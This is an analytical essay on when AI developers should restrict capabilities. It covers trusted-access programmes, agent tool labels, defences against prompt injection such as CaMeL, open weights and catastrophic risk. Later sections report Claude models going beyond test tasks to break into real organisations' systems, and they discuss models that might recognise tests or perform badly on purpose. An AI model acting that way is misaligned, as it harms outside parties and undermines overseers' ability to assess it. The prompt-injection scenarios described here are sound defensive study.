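Some people can benefit from a powerful model without being able to give it instructions. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would run inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches. Customers receive a list of flaws and fixes but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put the model into their products in the same way.

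A product that can do only a few things reduces the need to judge a user's intentions. It is also likely to reach small organisations that have no security staff who could be verified. But its results can still help an attacker. Claude Security is meant for code that customers own, but someone could submit a copy of another group's open-source program. As Anthropic notes in its description of Fable 5's classifiers, people can sometimes work out an exploit from a patch.

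### Companies as gatekeepers

All these schemes let companies decide who gets the strongest tools. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI tries to avoid this by using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and by automating more of the decisions over time.

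The companies that grant access have so far kept a good deal of discretion. OpenAI's terms for biology research let it suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" without a refund. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also makes the second decision. Both companies also sell security products, so they may have to judge applications from competitors.

Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's checks to the ones banks make on their customers. Banks verify identities, learn what normal activity looks like for a customer, and watch high-risk customers more closely. The comparison suggests that such checks can work on a large scale, but AI companies mostly write their own rules, while governments write the rules for banks and supervise how banks apply them.

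Governments are not necessarily better gatekeepers, as the gaps in Lutnick's June list showed. Published criteria are at least better than the secret list for GPT-5.6 Sol, because applicants can see what evidence to collect. An independent appeals process would help more, and companies wouldn't have to relax their standards.

### Identity checks and stored conversations

Verification also requires users to hand over personal data. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in June that Anthropic's identity checks could involve a scan of an ID, a photo or video, and a template of the user's facial geometry. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* adds that a contractor, Persona, holds the ID and selfie data, but Anthropic can see the records when needed, such as to handle an appeal. This keeps the data off Anthropic's systems, but users have to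 trust two companies.

For 30 days by default, Anthropic also keeps records of how people use Mythos models, so that it can look for misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that a White House framework for sharing new models with the government before release uses the same period, and raises the concern that safety monitoring could also give the government visibility into customers' use. The matching periods do not show that officials can read customers' conversations. Still, a bank's security team might hesitate to put a list of the bank's unpatched flaws on another company's servers.

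Storing conversations helps investigators spot ransomware requested in harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's proposed compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks run there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This gives the customer more privacy but makes it partly responsible for investigating itself. Anthropic is still introducing the system, which is for organisations, so independent researchers can't use it to avoid the default storage.

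### Who gets left out

In the invented example with 990 defenders, screening wrongly turned away 99. Real schemes will mostly exclude people who have trouble proving who they are and what they do, such as students, hobbyists and new firms, rather than a random group of defenders. An individual can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic or apply for OpenAI's Red tier, however skilled he is. Helton notes that offensive research can no longer come from an anonymous account, which matters to a researcher who fears a lawsuit from the company whose software he is testing.

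The companies offer these people some help. Independent researchers can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which cover most defensive work. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. But when Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

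Nationality and location can also keep people out. Glasswing's new partners in June came from countries including Britain, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. But Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

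A hospital could therefore be denied access because of its government's laws, even if its staff are entirely trustworthy. A hospital that has to obey a security service can't promise to keep the model to itself, so the refusal isn't just prejudice against foreigners. But the hospital still has to defend itself against attackers, and it can't become eligible by improving its own conduct. For such users, a product that delivers only patches may be the best compromise.

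### Risk assessments of the trusted versions

A company that lifts safeguards for some users needs to know how much risk those users add. GovAI's 19 October report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, found that evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard deployment to outside customers. Trusted access programmes "receive less consistent attention", although they may change a model's risk considerably.

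A model offered only to trusted users can carry more risk than one offered to the public. Suppose a public model has a million users, 100 of them want to do serious harm, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of their attempts, so that on average 0.1 attackers succeed. A trusted version has only 5,000 accounts, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being used by someone with the same aim, such as a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. That makes 0.25 attackers on average, with few safeguards to stop them, so the trusted version would carry more than twice the risk of the public one. If the public safeguards stopped only 99% of attempts, one attacker would succeed on average, and the public version would be riskier.

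OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models, and Anthropic requires them for its two higher tiers, probably to guard against stolen accounts. From 15 December, Anthropic will also require them for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived access keys there. These measures make theft harder, but they don't show how much harm a thief could do with the model.

*Made with Fable 5.1* says that Anthropic tested how far Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical and biological weapons, using expert testers, automated evaluations and an exercise with PhD-level biologists. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next risk tier. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of this risk, although it had given outside reviewers a similar version of the model to study other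 dangers. The review recommends independent checks because Anthropic's conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence.

GovAI's five priorities include having developers evaluate the biological risks of trusted access deployments specifically. GovAI also recommends that developers report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and publish uplift results in a standard format so regulators can compare companies.

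## Safety labels on the tools that AI agents use

Even when its user is verified, an agent can do something the user never asked for, because it also reads text from strangers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. So developers also try to control what agents do, and many start by labelling the agents' tools.

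A language model by itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request with the tool's name and the details, such as a file to open, a web page to fetch, a message to send or a command to run. Ordinary software called the client passes the request to the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets one agent use tools from many suppliers. Each supplier runs a program called a server, which sends the client a list of tools and can attach four hints to each. A March 2026 post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the hints and how a client might use them:

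| Hint | Meaning | If the hint is missing | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | Assume it is not read-only | Skip the request for approval |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things | Assume it is destructive | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | Assume repeating it has an effect | Retry after a failure |
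| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Assume it does | Check the result for untrusted text |

Each hint is a small capability label, since it stays the same whatever the user wants done. The defaults are cautious, but many servers omit the hints and some clients don't apply the defaults strictly.

The specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest supplier could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original review how a client could use such information if it couldn't trust it.

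An accurate hint doesn't enforce anything either. The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, to guarantee that a tool can't send data out. It also warns that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on the agent's other tools, so the tool is neither safe nor dangerous by itself.

### Three tools that look harmless

Suppose Maria asks her agent to look up a hotel's check-in time and send it to her colleague Tom with the travel plan from her files. The agent has one tool that reads her private files, one that fetches text from the web and one that sends messages. The first two are read-only. The third only adds a message, so its supplier can truthfully mark it as non-destructive. A client that warned only about destructive tools would run all three without a warning.

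Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, a weakness called prompt injection. Someone who controls a web page can therefore try to steer an agent that reads it. For now, we assume that each tool does only its own job, so the web tool can't send Maria's data out and her files contain nothing from strangers.

| Tools the agent has | What could still go wrong | Could outside text cause a leak? |
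| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | It misreads a file | No |
| Web | It believes a false page | No |
| Messages | It sends a badly worded message | No |
| Files and web | A false page distorts its answer to Maria | No, it can't send anything |
| Files and messages | It sends Tom the wrong file by mistake | No, it reads no outside text |
| Web and messages | A page prompts it to send unwanted messages | No, it has nothing private |
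| All three | All of the above | Yes |

Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. One tool can have several of these properties. An ordinary web tool can also send information out, because the address it requests can contain data. Maria's agent might therefore have all three properties with only the file and web tools. Willison mentions a GitHub server that had all three by itself, since it could read public posts, open private code and publish changes.

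Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often "skills" that look harmless individually become risky together. Skills are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. The researchers checked 1,520 of them for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over a network. They found that 651 skills had none of these combinations on their own, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills did.

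Most of these alarms were false. People reviewed 200 flagged cases and found a real risk in about 18%, after weighting by how common each combination was. Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky, which is more than 8,000 pairs that checking skills one at a time would miss. The same 651 skills form about 46 million groups of three, too many for people to label by hand. Software can work out the combined properties when a user installs a skill, but a client that blocked every flagged pair would mostly block harmless ones.

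### A dangerous tool on a disposable machine

Labels on single tools can also be too strict. A command line lets an agent run almost any program, including ones that erase files, so an honest supplier would mark it as destructive and open-world.

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a command line on a temporary virtual machine. The machine holds a copy of a public program and no passwords, has no network connection, and disappears after an hour. If the agent erases everything, the programmer starts another machine and loses a few minutes' work. But if the label makes the client ask for approval of every command, the programmer would spend 50 minutes approving 300 commands at ten seconds each.

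On Maria's laptop, which has her passwords and an internet connection, the same command line would have all three of Willison's properties. Model Context Protocol warns that a single planted instruction could make an agent with an unrestricted command line leak data. The label is about right for the laptop but far too strict for the temporary machine.

A virtual machine that can reach the company's network is not isolated. Even on an isolated machine, the agent may write a program that does harm once somebody runs it elsewhere, so the programmer should review the finished program, which is one check instead of 300.

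### Limits on combinations

Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the three-way combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar advice into a limit. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
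- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for instance by a person who approves its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file.

Under this rule, Maria would have to approve the message to Tom before the agent sent it. Meta also allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session. Maria's agent could look up the hotel and then lose its ability to communicate before opening her files, but she would have to send the message herself.

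Companies can build such limits into their permission systems. In an example from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent with permission to read a database can't also have permission to send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the software removes the permission to communicate.

These limits still depend on accurate labels for each tool. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's simple scheme, which marks tools red if they expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if they take critical actions. An agent can then avoid using red and blue tools together. The labels are useful because software combines them before making any decision.

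Limits on combinations can also cover harmless tasks. A help desk agent that reads a customer's letter, looks up her order and replies has all three of Meta's properties, even if the letter is routine. If the agent writes 500 replies a day, staff may soon approve them without reading them, which Meta recognises as a way for its rule to fail. Meta gives no figures for how many useful tasks the rule would block or delay. It also warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes.

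### A policy for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for every request. A language model reads the request and some trusted facts, such as the user's name and contacts, and lists the permitted actions with a reason for each. An ordinary program then checks every action against the list. Outside text can't cause that program to make an exception, and the model that writes the policy never receives the text.

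For example, if Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy may let it send email only from her account to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require it. If she later asks the agent to clear out old newsletters, the new policy can permit deletion.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this on 20 office tasks, running each five times. They compared it with two fixed policies, which are close to what a client would do if it relied only on labels for each tool:

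| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The forwarding test used a planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca allowed this only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed almost as many tasks under Conseca as under the permissive policy, which always allowed the forwarding. The trial was small, with one planted request and tasks that the researchers had invented. The strict policy was bound to score zero because every task required some kind of change.

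A policy for Maria's request would let the agent message Tom and nobody else. A web page could not redirect the message, but it might still get the agent to send Tom a salary file instead of the travel plan. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Progent, another system that limits an agent's permissions. Progent's list of approved recipients doesn't account for why the agent is contacting someone. On Agent-Sentry's own test, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks and completed 69.2% of legitimate tasks.

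### Rules that follow the data

*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) argues that to tell whether an agent has leaked protected data, evaluators need to trace what data moved, where it went and who authorised it. CaMeL, a 2025 design, applies such checks while the agent works. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes the plan. A second model reads outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and applies rules before each tool call.

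For Maria, the plan would be to fetch the hotel's page, extract the check-in time, open the travel plan and send both to Tom. A malicious page could supply a false time, but it could not add a step or substitute the salary file. A data rule could also check whether Tom may see the travel plan. But the agent would fail if the hotel gave its check-in time on a second page that the plan didn't include.

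Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how fixing the plan in advance, without any data rules, affects the share of tasks that agents complete. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks that a main agent shares out among four specialised agents. GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of the tasks without CaMeL and 82.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. Across five models, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points.

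Adding data rules reduces task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents' resistance to prompt injection. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs without data rules and 37.5% with them. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 53.0% to 29.0%, for another design that plans first. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while a rival design completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

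In *SPA*, the data rules reduced successful attacks from 0.4% of attempts to none, but agents completed 24 fewer tasks in every 100. If attackers targeted one task in 1,000, a rough estimate is that users would lose about 60,000 completed tasks for each attack prevented. That would be unreasonable for restaurant bookings but might be acceptable for very large bank transfers. The rules would be more valuable if real attackers succeeded more often than the fixed attacks in a test, as they may.

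Data rules can interfere less with an agent's work if they allow planned exceptions. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which can approve a particular use of untrusted data while it is writing its plan, before it has read any. For example, if the user asks it to pay a bill, it can approve taking the amount from the bill. Using GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with the rules switched on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The completion rates have wide margins of error because there were only 16 tasks.

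Both of Randori's failures came from a task in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the file was fake. Randori had permission to use the file, and a rule about where data comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one. Without planned exceptions, Randori blocked this attack but could not do some legitimate tasks.

Checking each agent separately can miss a danger, just as checking each tool can. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that outside text that one CaMeL agent treated as data could end up in a second agent's instructions. They fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. In their security tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks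 might succeed.

Data rules are hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A rule can check the recipient of an email, but a click specifies only a position on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click can log in or delete data, depending on what is at that position. They therefore left out the data rules and had the agent plan for many possible screens in advance. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and a fake button could still make it follow the wrong branch of its plan.

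## When restricting the whole capability is the better choice

Data rules for agents and access tiers for users work only if someone can find out the relevant facts and act on them in time. Restricting the whole capability doesn't depend on those facts, so it can be the better choice when users can fake the context, nobody can take the capability back, a single failure would be disastrous, or the AI system itself causes the harm.

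### Forged context

Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and so does anyone who wants to spread that germ. Anthropic used this example to explain why it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It wrote that sophisticated actors exploit this overlap and make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

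A state could set up a real institute whose scientists publish real papers on vaccines, as the Soviet Union did, and with little forgery the institute might well pass a check on its identity, affiliation and research purpose. Chips in China pose a similar problem, since a tenant can start using them for something else after the inspector leaves.

In the example with 990 defenders and ten attackers, screening admitted 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. If half of the attackers can fake their way in, screening yields 891 − 5H, where H is the harm each attacker can do with access. A ban is then better once H exceeds about 178, compared with 1,782 when screening admits only 5% of attackers.

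| Attackers who pass the screen | Screening beats open access above | A ban beats screening above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | H = 10.4 | H = 1,782 |
| 20% | H = 12.4 | H = 446 |
| 50% | H = 19.8 | H = 178 |
| 90% | H = 99 | H = 99 |

In the last row, the company admits attackers and defenders at the same rate. This is no better than picking applicants at random, so screening is never the best option.

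Forgery also strengthens the case for an imperfect ban. A ban that 5% of attackers could get around was never worthwhile when only 5% passed the screen, but it is the best option for H above 198 when half of them pass.

The attackers who get through may also be the ones who would do the most harm. Suppose nine of the ten are amateurs who would each do 10 units of harm with the model, and the tenth works for a state and would do 2,000. A screen that catches all the amateurs but misses the professional stops 90% of the attackers but only about 4% of the harm. The figure of 2,000 may be too high, though, because a state with its own laboratories and experts needs the model less.

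Suppose a company responds by adding a second check that also stops half of the attackers and turns away another tenth of the defenders. If the two checks are independent, a quarter of the attackers get in, and a ban becomes better only when H reaches about 321. But someone who has built a convincing laboratory will probably pass both. It may be more effective to give only results to users the company is unsure about, as Claude Security does with its patches. This works better in computer security than in biology, where the result a scientist needs, such as a method for growing a virus, is often the dangerous part.

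### Open weights

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open models, says they come with "no undo button". A company that lets the wrong person use a hosted model can close that person's account and improve its checks. Once it has published the weights, it can't do either for the copies people have downloaded.

Waiting is more valuable when a release can't be withdrawn, as with published weights. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Publishing the weights would bring 100 units of benefit a year for five years, but also 600 units of harm a year if the model is dangerous. Publishing today is worth 200 units on average. If a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 360, because the developer would publish only a safe model and get four years of benefits. If the developer could release the model today and withdraw it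 after a year if it proved dangerous, that would be worth 400. The advantage of waiting disappears if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

Safeguards built into the weights don't solve the problem, because users can train them away. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which a few harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and attackers could get the model to write those examples itself. Researchers have also broken leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples. People have modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

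The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. But one skilled team can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else. The report adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to last longer, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that models trained this way resist tampering much better and do no worse on unrelated tasks. A user can still give such a model the missing scientific papers and ask it to work from them.

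Before publishing weights, a developer can't assess the model's users because it doesn't know who they will be, but it can assess what the model can do, including what a well-funded team could get out of it with further training. The framework recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one. This is probably the strongest case for a capability label on AI.

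It is much less clear how much harm open models add. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

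Publishing gpt-oss-120b therefore probably added little to what an attacker could already download. But the same scores show that open models as a group had nearly caught up with closed ones, so each company could argue that its own release added little while the total risk grew. The scores also come from a test of knowledge, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did not do clearly better than those without it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations in 2026 still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

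The main argument against restricting weights is that open models have benefits that hosted models can't fully provide. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and a clinic without reliable internet can use one too. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. Speakers of less common languages can adapt it without waiting for a company to do so. An organisation that fails a trusted access check because of its country's laws can still download an open model and look for flaws in its own software.

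Those benefits are a good reason to restrict only a few models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that even the ten most downloaded open models differ so much in capability and risk that one "open-weight" label shouldn't cover them all. A developer can also release a model in stages. For GLM-5.3, the Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners test it, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents this release as a good example, so it is praising its own work. Still, the stages did give the company chances to stop the release.

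### Very large harms

Only two laboratories in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold the smallpox virus. Accidents can happen even in the hands of the many other scientists who could be trusted with it. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox after catching a strain that a laboratory on the floor below was studying. An outbreak today could kill millions of people, since few are now vaccinated. The restriction also prevents fairly little useful work, because hardly anyone needs the live virus, and even the vaccine contains a different, much milder one.

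A powerful biology model is a harder case because many people would benefit from it. Suppose wide access to one brings $1 billion of benefits a year, and the worst outcome is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm then exceeds the benefits if access raises the yearly chance of that pandemic by more than 1 in 10,000. It would be hard for a company to build safeguards that fail so rarely, and even harder to prove that it had.

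The same example shows how little anyone knows about such risks. If the true chance of a disaster were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times too high, there would still be a 99% chance of ten years without one. If it were one in a million, that chance would be 99.999%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore hardly help to tell the two apart. *Beyond the Binary* similarly argues that the lack of observed widespread catastrophic misuse of open models so far is not good evidence that they are safe.

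Experts can instead estimate the chance of completing each step of an attack and multiply the results, but this also multiplies the uncertainty. Suppose one group tries each year, its plan has five steps, and experts put the chance of completing each step at between 5% and 20%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then between about 1 in 3.2 million and 1 in 3,100. The limit of 1 in 10,000 lies inside that range, so the estimate is too imprecise to decide whether to allow access.

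Companies' own assessments have similar weaknesses. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research.

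There is some evidence that the attackers exist. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in biology trials and had blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This makes an attempt more plausible, but it doesn't show how likely one is to succeed.

An argument from the worst case can be made against almost any technology, because people can imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh any benefit. The calculation also has to include disasters that the capability might prevent. Suppose the biology model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic, but helps scientists reduce the yearly chance of an equally bad natural one from 2% to 1.9%. The reduction is ten times as large as the added risk, so a ban would make a pandemic more likely. The size of that reduction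 would be just as hard to verify as the chance of an attack. Officials who want to restrict a capability because of an extreme harm should at least be able to describe how the harm would happen and which step the capability makes easier.

### Harm from the AI system itself

The UK AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy a user as an AI company could find. In one test, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A check on the user's identity, purpose and authority to run the test would have found nothing wrong.

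Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records but missed the fourth, which had happened in January. It later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

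Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two faults in the models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The poor operational security is a reason to control where the models run. Without a route to the internet, the same models could not have reached anyone's systems, and the UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. So restricting where a model runs may be enough, even when the user's purpose reveals little about the risk.

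A closed environment may not be enough for a model that can find its own way out. The model's safety then depends on what it tries to do and what it can do, and researchers can test its abilities more easily than its aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered this problem for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe in this way was low.

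The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

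If limited ability is the main reason to consider a model safe, people need to know when that ability grows, and a capability threshold is a natural way to find out. METR has relied on this reason before, in its May review and, in part, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. That reason gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

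Such a threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that deliberately performs badly in a test would get a reassuring label, even though its deception is a reason for more caution.

A label given at release may also come too late, since a company's own staff can use a model for months before the public does. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to assess misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. Company-wide assessments would cover models that the company never sells, and could consider how closely the company monitors them.

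### Defences outside the model

A society can reduce the harm from a capability instead of restricting it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they conclude that defences can't depend only on aligning models and stopping their spread. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier disputed that safety is a property of the model. The three researchers want several kinds of defence and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from AI, the most neglected. Examples of resilience include repairing software quickly, checking DNA orders and keeping backups.

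Resilience can change which restriction is best. In the example where half of the attackers pass the screen, a ban is the right choice at H = 250, because screening would yield −359. If better defences cut H to 100, screening yields 391 and becomes the better choice. The same defences help against attackers who evade a ban or use someone else's open model. For example, a hospital with backups can restore its files whether a criminal, a spy or a misaligned agent deleted them.

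The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* includes a society's resilience in its risk thresholds, so a model may be acceptable to publish in one society but too dangerous in another. This is hard to apply to open weights, because people in every country can download them as soon as they are published. A model published in a country with good defences can do most of its damage in a country with poor ones.

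Kapoor and colleagues also argue that organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. If so, it will also limit how fast society can defend itself. A small criminal group can start using a new model within days, while a hospital may need months to replace an old computer system. Against a new virus, a country may have no vaccine at first. Defences outside the model are therefore more convincing for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud than for a fast, very large harm.

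Kapoor and colleagues accept that delay can provide valuable time, but its value depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the systems of 1,000 hospitals, and engineers who have the model can fix the flaw at 50 hospitals a month. If the company gives only those engineers access for six months, they can fix 300 hospitals' systems, leaving 700 exposed when attackers get the model. If the engineers don't have access either, and can't find the flaw without the model, all 1,000 hospitals will still be exposed.
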